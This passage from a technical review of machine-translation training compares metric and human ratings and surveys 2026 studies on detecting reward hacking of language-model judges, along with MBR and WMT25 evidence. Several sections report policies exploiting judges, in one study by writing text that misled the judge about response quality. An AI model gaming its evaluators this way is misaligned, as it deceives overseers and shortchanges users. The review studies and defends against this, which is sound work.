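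| Language pair | MetricX, Gemma 3 → TranslateGemma | Human MQM, Gemma 3 → TranslateGemma |
|---|---|---|
| English→Italian | 2.60 → 1.88 | 2.5 → 1.8 |
| English→German | 1.63 → 1.19 | 2.2 → 2.3 |
| English→Marathi | 4.11 → 3.17 | 4.7 → 3.1 |
| English→Korean | 3.43 → 2.81 | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| English→Swahili (Kenya) | 5.92 → 4.45 | 5.2 → 4.2 |
| English→Chinese | 2.47 → 1.86 | 7.4 → 6.3 |
| English→Serbian | 3.75 → 2.78 | 10.4 → 8.7 |
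| Czech→Ukrainian | not tested | 6.3 → 5.3 |
| Czech→German | not tested | 10.2 → 10.3 |
| Japanese→English | not tested | 11.6 → 13.4 |

Human raters saw an improvement in seven of the ten language pairs, so most of the gain was real. The exceptions were translation into German, which did not improve, and Japanese to English, which got worse by 1.8 points, more than a third of the penalty for a major error. MetricX's error score fell by 27 per cent for English to German, almost the same as for Italian, but human raters saw a gain in Italian and none in German. The automatic evaluation included no translation into English, so the published MetricX scores could not have shown the decline in Japanese to English.

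Human raters and metrics disagreed more about the smaller models. On average over the 55 pairs, both MetricX and COMET-22 rated the 12-billion-parameter TranslateGemma above the original 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Human raters, who scored ten pairs, preferred TranslateGemma for Italian and, barely, Marathi. They scored the two models equally for Swahili and preferred Gemma 3 for the other seven pairs. Over all ten, TranslateGemma averaged 7.9 MQM points and Gemma 3 averaged 6.4.

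Serbian is the most extreme case. MetricX rated the 12-billion-parameter TranslateGemma slightly better than the 27-billion-parameter one, at 2.68 against 2.78, but human raters scored the smaller model much worse, at 15.8 points against 8.7. The report doesn't explain the difference. The smaller model might have made mistakes that MetricX doesn't detect, or the WMT 2025 texts might have been much harder for it.

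The team traced the drop in Japanese-to-English quality to mistranslated names and found that other kinds of error had decreased. But they don't report results for the models between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so either stage could have caused the problem with names. They also don't report any run that leaves out one of the five rewards, so it is unknown whether AutoMQM's word-level scores produced most of the improvement, whether chrF prevented any exploitation of MetricX, or whether the naturalness rater gave higher scores to familiar-sounding names than to correct ones.

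## Detecting exploitation of language-model judges

The experiments in this section date from 2026 and used language models as judges on mathematics, factual questions, medical advice and general requests. None involved translation. Translation researchers use similar judges and often the same algorithm, GRPO, but each result would apply to translation only under certain conditions. A developer could use some of the methods before training, some during it, and others only on the finished model.

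### Before training

A developer can audit a judge by giving it faulty outputs and counting how many it accepts. That count ignores how often the policy would produce such outputs. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, took both into account. If the policy writes a faulty pattern in a share $p$ of its outputs, the judge accepts that pattern at a false-positive rate FPR, and each training step samples $N$ outputs, then

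$$\text{exposure}=N\times p\times \mathrm{FPR}$$

Exposure is the number of rewarded faulty outputs to expect per step at the start of training.

Lyu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the policy for solving mathematics problems, and a language model compared its answers with the correct ones. They listed 14 worthless patterns that such judges sometimes accept, including a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" with no working, and a bare claim that the answer is correct. Without intervention, the policy wrote one of these only 19 times in 174,760 outputs, so they added the patterns to its fine-tuning data at different rates, then ran GRPO against seven judges with 256 outputs per step.

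The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's false-positive rate alone correctly predicted this first pattern in six of these runs, and the policy's own rate alone did so in two. The policy never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92.

Exposure also distinguished well between patterns that the policy exploited and those it did not. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, a randomly chosen exploited pattern had higher exposure than a randomly chosen unexploited one 97.4 per cent of the time. For the false-positive rate alone, the figure was 93.7 per cent, so the policy's rate added more to predicting which pattern came first than to predicting whether a pattern was at risk.

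Six further runs paired a pattern that the judge accepted more often with one that the policy wrote more often. In one pairing, the judge accepted one pattern 90 per cent of the time and the other 61 per cent, but the policy wrote the less accepted pattern several times as often and exploited it first. Predictions that Lyu and colleagues recorded before training were right in all six runs.

The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether the policy would exploit it. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9 per cent accuracy in all three runs and one with 93.3 per cent accuracy in one of three.

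Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, and GRPO's formula suggests why. With a yes-or-no reward and a group of eight, if the judge accepts a share $q$ of the outputs, each accepted output has the advantage

$$A=\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The advantage is 1.87 at $q=0.2$ and 0.70 at $q=0.64$, so a worthless output that the judge accepts has much more influence when few other outputs succeed. The same could happen in languages that a translation model writes badly.

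To use exposure in translation, a developer would need a way to detect the faulty outputs automatically, and the policy would have to produce them often enough. Text in the wrong language probably meets both conditions. WALAR's starting model produced about 20 such outputs per 256. If the judge overrated one in ten of those, the exposure would be about 2, near the lowest level at which the policy exploited a pattern in the mathematics runs. That level could differ for translation, where judges give graded scores and "accepted" would have to be redefined, for example as scoring above the group's average.

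The method covers only faults that a developer thinks to list, and it doesn't predict what happens after the first exploit. In three of the four runs where a common pattern competed with one the judge accepted more often, the more accepted pattern had replaced the common one by step 300. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the winning pattern by rule in two earlier runs, the policy exploited another one only 10 and 20 steps later than it had exploited the original, so relying on language and length checks is risky.

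Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asked what determines how fast and how far a policy exploits its judge. One possibility is the gap in capability between the two, and another is the judge's own ability. Policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters solved school mathematics problems, while judges that were mostly larger saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. They were in much the same position as a QE judge. Wang measured how far each policy fooled its judge with

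$$h=\frac{\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FPR}_0}{1-\mathrm{FPR}_0}$$

where $\mathrm{FPR}_0$ is the judge's false-positive rate before training. For the larger policy and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the rate rose from 22 to 54 per cent, so $h$ was 0.41.

Before training, Wang also measured each judge's AUC, the probability that it scores a correct solution above a wrong one. Over 12 combinations of policy and judge, the correlation between AUC and the level that $h$ reached late in training was −0.69, so policies fooled better judges less. The correlation with the capability gap was only −0.30, and its confidence interval included zero. The gap also didn't explain well how quickly policies fooled judges. The smaller policy fooled a 3-billion-parameter judge 3.5 times sooner than the larger policy fooled the 7-billion-parameter judge, although the first pair had the wider gap. But Wang acknowledges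 that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

A judge's size is a poor substitute for measuring its accuracy. With the smaller policy, judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three model families ended with $h$ at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

Wang found the judge's accuracy informative, while Lyu and colleagues did not, probably because the policies exploited different kinds of error. In Wang's runs, the judge accepted fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes, such as correct working followed by a wrong final sum, and AUC measures how well a judge catches those. In Lyu and colleagues' study, the policies exploited strings that ordinary accuracy tests don't contain. Translation involves both kinds of error, so a judge's accuracy on typical translations indicates only how well it catches ordinary mistakes.

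For Wang's result to help with translation, people would need to rate several of the policy's translations of each source, because GRPO compares only translations of the same source. A judge could have a high AUC over a whole test set just because its scores track how easy each sentence is to translate.

### During training

It is hard to test a warning system for reward hacking when nobody knows when the hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting the fault themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary judge's score:

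$$J_{\mathrm{biased}}=J_{\mathrm{clean}}+0.5\,b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the output has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the output itself, and a particular format. Each run planted one feature and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. The training data were general instructions and health questions.

They dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which two smoothed measures both passed set thresholds: the average gap between the biased and clean scores, and the share of high-scoring outputs with the planted feature. They repeated the calculation with 12 pairs of thresholds and reported the most common result as the onset, along with the full range.

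| Task | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad outputs during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means it was more common in good ones. Within each task, hacking started sooner when the ratio was higher, perhaps because training reinforced the feature along with the good answers that contained it. However, six runs provide little evidence, and this pattern does not hold across the two tasks.

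No hacking appeared in the other two settings, blessings in instructions and format in health answers. The researchers suggest that the features were too rare there. This is consistent with the idea of exposure, since a policy can't be rewarded for something it never produces.

After onset, features seemed to spread faster if the model could produce them easily. The format spread slowest, and when asked for it, the untrained model produced it in only 66 per cent of attempts, compared with at least 95 per cent for the other three features. A multilingual model can easily write English, so English answers to requests for another language would probably spread quickly once a judge rewarded them.

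Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent to find the onset from training logs. Its inputs were the prompts, outputs, rubrics (written lists of grading criteria) and overall scores, but not the separate clean score or the bonus. The agent compared early outputs with late ones, guessed what had changed, counted how often the suspected change appeared, and narrowed down the training step at which it began.

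The agent's best version was off from the reference onset by 4 to 16 steps in five of the six runs. In the sixth, which had the format bias, it was 82 steps late but still within the range. Two simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation failed to detect the hacking in three runs. The comparison included only runs with hacking, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

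In translation, such an agent could probably notice repeated hotel reviews or a drift towards classical Chinese from the outputs alone. It could notice a missing "not" only if it read both languages well and compared each output with its source. Translation researchers could test this by planting a bias, such as a bonus for a stock phrase.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a warning sign in the policy's probabilities. Their team at Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and science questions. A judge checked each answer against a rubric written for that question. They used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one, and kept a panel of three leading models out of training.

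Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent for medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent for science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend.

The panel is expensive to run, so Mahmoud and colleagues developed a second measure that needs no judge at all. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers to each question, and calculated how probable the policy found those same answers with and without the rubric:

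$$\Delta=\mathrm{mean}\big(\ell_{\text{without rubric}}-\ell_{\text{with rubric}}\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If $\Delta$ is −0.3, removing the rubric makes a typical token about 26 per cent less likely. As the policy learns to meet the criteria without being told them, $\Delta$ moves towards zero.

With the weak judge, $\Delta$ peaked in the middle of training and then levelled off or fell, while the judge's reward kept rising. In the four main runs, the correlation between $\Delta$ and the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97, and $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of when those scores did. A developer could therefore use $\Delta$ to decide when to stop training. The main caution is that each setting was run only once.

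This would work for translation only if the criteria changed how the policy translates. A general instruction to be accurate might change so little that $\Delta$ would start near zero and give no signal. A list of the names, terms and facts that each translation must preserve would be closer to Scale's rubrics. Even with that list in its prompt, a policy that writes poor Swahili may not improve.

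### After training

After training, a developer can score the policy with a stronger held-out judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this check on policies that answered general requests. They treated gpt-oss-120b's scores as the standard and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce them. Some of these judges scored responses immediately, while others, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, reasoned in writing first.

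The check worked for judges that did not reason. Most policies eventually earned the top score of 9 from the judge used in training, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. With larger training judges, up to 14 billion parameters, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and fell later, but neither larger judges nor a KL penalty prevented the fall.

When policies were trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the scores gpt-oss-120b gave them rose along with the reward, slowly at first and much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps. But when the researchers read about 100 outputs from a Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge, they found that it consistently wrote text that misled the judge about the quality of the response instead of doing what users asked. Rewriting the instructions for gpt-oss-120b to guard against this did not help.

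The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. In GPT-4.1's comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, the policy scored 89.6 per cent, higher than Gemini 2.5's 85.2 per cent. It scored only 39.1 per cent on the benchmark's other part, but a policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge reached 86.2 per cent there by similar means. Policies trained with single-response judges from the two Qwen starting models did not achieve the same results.

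Testing the judges on ordinary responses gave no warning of this. The table gives their agreement with gpt-oss-120b, where 100 is perfect.

| Judge used in training | Agreement | Did gpt-oss-120b's scores expose the hacking? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Yes |
| 4B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | No |
| 4B, reasoning trained by reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Yes |

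The last two judges differ by less than a point, yet gpt-oss-120b could expose the hacking only when the training judge had not learned from its reasoning. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to this reasoning is essential for training policies that gpt-oss-120b rates highly. The reasoning may also have passed on gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses, so that a policy exploiting the small judge learned to exploit the large one. Shared weaknesses can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 had no such connection to the training judge.

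The same failure could occur in translation if a generative judge's prompt included the output and the policy happened to produce text that influenced the verdict. Unlike most open-ended tasks, however, translation can also be checked with a metric such as chrF. Text aimed at the judge would not raise the chrF score, and an output that did not translate the source would score badly.

### Errors that judges share

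A second judge helps only where its errors differ from the first judge's. Wang tested the overlap by giving a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge wrong solutions that had fooled Qwen judges. On the same scale as $h$, solutions that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge scored 0.05 and −0.18 for the two policies, so they hardly fooled Llama. Those that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges scored between 0.07 and 0.36, although some were correct answers that the software had misread as wrong. A judge from another family can therefore catch many exploits, but perhaps fewer of those that get past a good judge.

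Mahmoud and colleagues found that the weak and strong judges in their study made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, although the weak judge made about seven times as many. Typically, a judge gave an answer credit for meeting only part of a criterion, for a claim it never stated, or for merely being on the right general topic. GPT-5.4 wrote the descriptions behind these categories, which might have made the mistakes look more alike than they were.

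Their panel also reversed its preference when it judged without the rubrics. On the medical run with the strong judge, it preferred the trained policy for 85.8 per cent of prompts with the rubrics, but the original model for 78.4 per cent without them. Without rubrics, it found the trained policy's answers more complete but less accurate and far less concise. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little of it penalised errors or padding.

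A translation judge could miss translations that add content to the source if its instructions stress complete meaning and say little about additions. An evaluator with the same instructions would miss the same errors, however capable it was.

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested whether a jury of several judges would solve the problem. They trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". Saying "I don't know" earned half the reward of an accepted answer. At a strict setting meant to discourage guessing, one judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers that a Llama model gave about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, when asked questions it had not trained on, the model refused to name 98 per cent of the former capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked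 the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94 per cent of those it had refused, so it had not forgotten them.

The jury caused almost the same loss. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three judges from other developers also rejected it 76 to 88 per cent of the time. A majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers, and the two models trained on that vote refused questions on 85 and 95 per cent of the former capitals they had known.

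A majority vote can correct an error only if most of the judges avoid it. If five judges each rejected 30 per cent of correct answers, independently of one another, the majority would reject only 16 per cent. But at the strict setting, the judges rejected 55 to 87 per cent of the models' correct answers about former states.

A few rejections caused most of the loss. Yue and Vance set the verdicts on those 12 answers by hand and left the rest of the reward unchanged. With none rejected, Llama refused to answer for 31 per cent of the former capitals it had known. It refused for 85 per cent with four rejected and 97 per cent with all 12 rejected.

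The damage did not show in the overall figures because the judges had mainly changed which questions the models refused. Models trained with the judges withheld answers they knew on 25.5 of every 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for models trained with random rejections that made them abstain equally often.

This could happen in translation only if the judges erred on a kind of text that the policy can recognise, and the policy had another way to translate it that the judges were less likely to penalise. For example, if judges penalised correct dialect words, the policy might replace them with standard ones everywhere. Yue and Vance tested whether blind spots spread like this in longer writing only once, on a task about refusing requests, and the result was inconclusive.

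The proposed checks would be easy to adapt to translation. Before training, a developer could have the judge score human-approved translations and count the low scores separately for names, idioms and dialect. After training, human ratings split into the same categories could reveal a drop in quality that doesn't show in the average.

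## Judge scores compared with human ratings

Few of the studies so far had people rate a policy both before and after training. Researchers have collected more human ratings for a simpler use of metrics, choosing among translations a model has already written. This doesn't change the model's weights, so any harm comes from the choice alone.

### Reranking and MBR decoding

In QE reranking, the model samples several translations of a source and keeps the one that a QE metric scores highest. MBR decoding uses a metric that needs a reference. No human translation is available at this point, so the method compares each candidate with all the others and keeps the one with the highest average score:

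$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y\in C}\ \frac{1}{|C|-1}\sum_{y'\in C,\ y'\neq y}u(x,y,y')$$

Here $C$ is the set of candidates for source $x$, and $u$ is the metric's score for $y$ with $y'$ as the reference. The idea is that a translation similar to many others is less likely to contain an odd mistake.

Suppose a German sentence says that Green left his band in 1970, three years after its founding. The model writes three translations, with these invented scores:

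| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | QE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Green left the band in 1970, three years after it formed. | – | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| B: Three years after the foundation, Green left the group in 1970. | 0.80 | – | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| C: Three years after its founding, Green left the band in 1980. | 0.84 | 0.88 | – | 0.86 | 0.84 |

QE reranking picks A. MBR picks C because its wording is closest to the other two, even though both of them have the right year.

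### Wrong numbers and names

In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used MBR decoding to look for faults in COMET. They trained small German–English models, sampled 100 translations per sentence, and compared the ones that different metrics selected. COMET selected a translation with 1980 instead of 1970, and another that misspelled the Algerian president's name, Tebboune, as "Tebboene". It selected such translations even when most other candidates had the correct number or name.

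They then checked by hand every number their software had flagged as a mismatch. Genuine errors made up 4.4 per cent of numbers when translations were selected with BLEU and 4.6 per cent with chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words. The figure was 7.2 per cent with a COMET model trained on overall quality scores and 16.6 per cent with one trained on MQM scores.

COMET did better in an earlier test at WMT, where it usually scored a correct human translation above a copy with swapped numbers. The two findings are compatible because the number was the only difference in the WMT test, so even a small penalty was enough to rank the correct translation higher. Sampled candidates differ in many ways at once, so better phrasing can outweigh a small penalty for a wrong number. GRPO groups are more like these sampled candidates than like the WMT pairs.

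Part of the problem came from using other candidates as references. When Amrhein and Sennrich selected the sample closest to human translations instead, COMET's disadvantage shrank but did not disappear. A policy trained with COMET and human references could therefore still learn to get numbers wrong. Retraining COMET on synthetic errors helped only a little. For translation into English, the score for matching numbers rose from 90.3 to 92.7, while beam search, which uses no metric, reached 95.9.

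### Related metrics overrate the same choices

A common precaution is to select with one metric and evaluate with another. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested whether this works. They sampled 128 translations per source from Gemini 1.0 Pro and used each of many metrics to select one. Their baseline was greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. The table shows some of the average scores over 14 language pairs. Lower scores are better for MetricX, and higher scores are better for the other metrics.

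| Selected with | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | COMET-22 | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (greedy) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 76.6 | 50.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 76.6 | 50.4 |
| COMET-22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 78.1 | 55.3 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 85.7 | 77.8 | 58.6 |

Each set of translations scored best on the metric used to select it. Selecting with MetricX also raised XCOMET scores by 3.2 points, so a researcher who used XCOMET as the held-out judge would have reported a clear improvement.

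Human raters used MQM to evaluate 400 segments in each of six directions: English to German, Hausa, Hindi, Malayalam and Swahili, and Chinese to English. They generally did not rate translations selected with a single metric better than those from greedy decoding, and in four cases, including MetricX for Chinese to English, they rated them significantly worse.

The types of errors also changed. On Chinese user reviews, selecting with MetricX cut the average penalty for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the penalty for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. In one example, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers that it hasn't yet but can go out in the afternoon. Selecting with either MetricX or XCOMET produced a fluent but incorrect translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. CometKiwi and COMET-22 scored that translation below the greedy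 one.

Earlier studies found that people preferred MBR output. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came mostly from fluency, and that newer language models already write so fluently that MBR has little left to improve. This explanation fits the split between fluency and accuracy, but they did not test it by repeating the experiment with an older model.

Combining metrics worked better. For each source, every metric ranked the 128 candidates, and the method kept the candidate with the best average rank. Using ranks prevents a metric whose scores vary more from dominating, much as separate normalisation does in MO-GRPO. The best combination included both learned metrics and metrics that count matching words or characters. Raters scored it significantly better than greedy decoding overall, and it was the best system in five of the six directions. In the shipping example, the method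 rejected the translation with the false claim about stock because some metrics ranked it low.

### Correcting the distorted score

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call the problem metric interference. It arises when developers evaluate a system with a metric that influenced it, or with a related one. In the paper's experiments, filtering training data with a metric caused mild interference, and the filtered models' scores improved on most metrics. MBR decoding caused much more interference. In English-to-Chinese translation, selecting translations with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered chrF from 43.2 to 39.8.

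They also tested two language models trained as judges, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, on Chinese to English:

| Selected with | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore | COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (greedy) | 3.54 | −6.07 | 81.58 | 49.80 |
| COMET | 3.58 | −5.83 | 82.32 | 48.87 |
| Prometheus 2 | 4.06 | −5.99 | 80.78 | 46.99 |
| InstructScore | 3.66 | −4.86 | 81.00 | 47.24 |

Each judge's selections scored slightly higher with the other judge but lower on COMET and chrF. No humans rated these selections, so the table can't show which scores were right, but agreement between two language-model judges is evidently weak evidence of quality. Outside translation, a policy trained on one such judge's scores also received undeservedly high scores from two others.

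The proposed correction, MINTADJUST, estimates the score the affected metric would have given without interference. A regression model first learns to predict COMET scores from chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX scores, using translations selected without any metric. It then predicts COMET scores for the MBR translations from their scores on the other four metrics. If COMET gives a translation 90 but translations with similar scores on the other metrics usually get 86, the corrected score is about 86.

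To test it, Pombal and colleagues used the 2024 round of WMT, where a system called Tower-v2 selected its outputs with COMET MBR. It came first in every language pair in the automatic ranking but not in the human one. They measured agreement with people by soft pairwise accuracy, or SPA:

$$\mathrm{SPA}=\binom{N}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\Big(1-\big|p^{h}_{ij}-p^{m}_{ij}\big|\Big)$$

For each pair among $N$ systems, $p^h_{ij}$ is the p-value of a test of whether people prefer system $i$ to system $j$, and $p^m_{ij}$ is the p-value of the same test on the metric's scores. If people clearly prefer one system ($p^h_{ij} = 0.02$) but the metric's scores barely separate the two ($p^m_{ij} = 0.40$), the pair contributes $1 - |0.02 - 0.40| = 0.62$. A metric therefore does well only if its p-values are close to those from the human ratings.

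| Metric | SPA, all comparisons with Tower-v2 | SPA, comparisons with the best systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 |

The correction hardly helps. Surprisingly, COMET, which was used to select the translations, did no worse than the metrics that were not. Either its bias was small compared with the metrics' ordinary errors, or the other metrics had most of the same bias. A version of MINTADJUST built only from reference-based metrics and trained on every other available system reached 0.866. But it was the best of many variants tested on the same data, so part of its advantage may be due to chance.

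### What applies to reinforcement learning

A metric has the same faults whether it selects translations or supplies a reward. If COMET gives too little weight to a wrong year when it selects a translation, it will do the same as a reward. The warning about related metrics also applies to reinforcement learning. Human raters found smaller gains than automatic judges did for TranslateGemma's smaller models and in MENLO's multilingual test, and both comparisons involved judges similar to the ones used in training.

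The amount of damage seen when a judge selects among samples doesn't predict the amount under reinforcement learning. An output with probability $p$ appears among $n$ samples with probability at most $np$, so selection can make it at most $n$ times as common. With 128 samples, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 outputs reaches at most 1.3 per cent of the selected ones. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update changes the probabilities used to draw the next samples. A policy trained on BLEURT produced a hotel review for a third of its test set, although samples from a sound English–German model are unlikely to include a hotel review for a sentence about politics.

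The benefit of combining metrics may also be smaller in training than in selection. In selection, the candidates are all translations the original model would plausibly write, and the combination only has to find one that no metric scores poorly. In training, a policy can find text that all the metrics overrate over thousands of steps. MINTADJUST has the same weakness, since it would predict a high COMET score for such text. Pombal and colleagues did not test it on models trained on a metric's preferences.

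### Two rankings at WMT25

The WMT competitions supply human ratings for dozens of systems, including some trained by reinforcement learning. In 2025 the organisers published an automatic ranking before the human ratings. Its score, AutoRank, used MetricX-24, xCOMET, CometKiwi and two language-model judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A. Kocmi and colleagues put the five sets of scores on a common scale, averaged them, and rescaled the averages so that the best system got 1 and the worst got the total number of systems. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, they used only chrF++, because nobody had established that the learned metrics were reliable for those languages.

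Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters built on Tencent's Hunyuan model, ranked first in automatic scoring for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people later rated. Human raters placed it in the joint top group for only three pairs: English to Italian, English to Korean and Czech to Ukrainian. They placed Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group for 14.

The table shows some of the largest changes in position, along with two systems that rose despite using reinforcement learning or reranking. The rankings include only systems that people rated and exclude the human translations.

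| System | Reported tuning or selection | Direction | Automatic position | Human position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | Preference tuning, possibly GRPO | English→Japanese | 1 | 7 |
| In2x | MBR | English→Japanese | 2 | 12 |
| GemTrans | Reinforcement learning | English→Russian | 7 | 14 |
| GemTrans | Reinforcement learning | English→Italian | 5 | 2 |
| Laniqo | MBR and QE | English→Italian | 10 | 18 |
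| Algharb | Preference tuning, MBR and QE | English→Chinese | 4 | 1 |
| Claude 4 | None reported | English→Chinese | 12 | 3 |
| Mistral-Medium | None reported | English→Japanese | 10 | 3 |

Kocmi and colleagues say that Shy-hunyuan-MT may have dropped in the human ratings because its developers used GRPO with xCOMET and a DeepSeek judge as the reward, although their own table of systems lists only fine-tuning and preference tuning for it. People still scored the system second for Czech, Russian and Chinese, ahead of several models many times its size.

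### Possible reasons for the differences

The separate metric scores from English to Czech fit the idea that optimisation inflates learned metrics:

| System | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX | GPT-4.1 as judge | Command A as judge | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.633 | 0.574 | −6.2 | 91.5 | 83.8 | 88.7 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 0.639 | −5.5 | 89.4 | 83.7 | 87.1 |
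| Claude 4 | 0.606 | 0.522 | −7.9 | 83.0 | 78.6 | 79.6 |
| Laniqo | 0.643 | 0.608 | −6.5 | 69.9 | 67.3 | 66.1 |

All three learned metrics scored Laniqo, which used minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding and quality estimation (QE), above Claude 4. Human raters scored Laniqo 13.5 points below Claude 4, and both language-model judges ranked it lower too. The two judges also scored Gemini above Shy-hunyuan-MT, though Command A's scores for them differed by only 0.1.

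Command A, Cohere's 111-billion-parameter model, allows a more direct comparison. The organisers ran the standard model, and a team entered a version with preference tuning, MBR and written reasoning. People rated both in eight translation directions. The table leaves out Maasai, where both scored below 2 out of 100. Lower AutoRank scores are better. Korean uses MQM, where scores closer to zero are better.

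| Direction | AutoRank, standard → tuned | Human score, standard → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| English→Czech | 8.8 → 3.6 | 76.4 → 82.6 |
| English→Ukrainian | 7.4 → 3.9 | 84.0 → 86.3 |
| English→Italian | 8.4 → 2.6 | 73.2 → 75.5 |
| Czech→Ukrainian | 4.6 → 1.3 | 86.4 → 88.7 |
| English→Korean | 6.0 → 2.9 | −4.7 → −4.3 |
| Czech→German | 4.8 → 2.1 | 86.8 → 85.6 |
| English→Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 → 4.1 | 74.0 → 34.6 |

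With tuning, AutoRank improved in all seven translation directions. Human scores improved in five, but fell slightly for German and sharply for Egyptian Arabic. The prompts also differed, so these changes may not be due to tuning alone.

In Egyptian Arabic, human raters gave the top four systems in the automatic ranking scores below 4 out of 100. Kocmi and colleagues observed that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, and that QE metrics usually receive no label for the target language. Optimisation isn't needed to explain such a failure, since Aya Expanse 8B, a small model the organisers ran unmodified, scored 2.0. Tuning may still have made the problem worse for Command A. If the metrics reward standard Arabic, selecting or training with them would push a system away from the dialect. This is a guess, because the organisers don't report how often each version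 used the dialect.

Judge scores also differ from human ratings for reasons unrelated to how developers trained their systems. Researchers usually validate learned metrics on single sentences, but WMT25 segments were paragraphs of about 100 words. The speech texts were automatic transcripts with recognition errors, so a system that correctly guessed the intended word would have produced a translation that didn't match the source given to the metrics. As a judge, Command A, which its developers had not optimised for Icelandic, scored the human translations into Icelandic 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did, although people ranked those translations first.

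Copying the source is a less likely cause. When Kocmi and colleagues tested CometKiwi, it scored the human translations 0.55 on average and an untranslated copy of the source 0.23. Mixtures of the two scored in between.

Reranked systems do not always fall in the human ranking. Algharb and Wenyiil, which both use reranking, shared first place with Gemini from English to Ukrainian. Part of the pattern also arises because ranks are relative. When optimised systems gain places in an automatic ranking, systems like Claude 4 lose places, and those systems then seem to rise in the human ranking.

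### Selecting references for WMT26

WMT26 included ten language pairs with no human reference translations. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (*In the Blind*, 2026) built substitutes by having seven models translate 3,277 documents with several prompts, then using QE metrics to select from the results. Their first method combined the rankings from MetricX-24 and CometKiwi.

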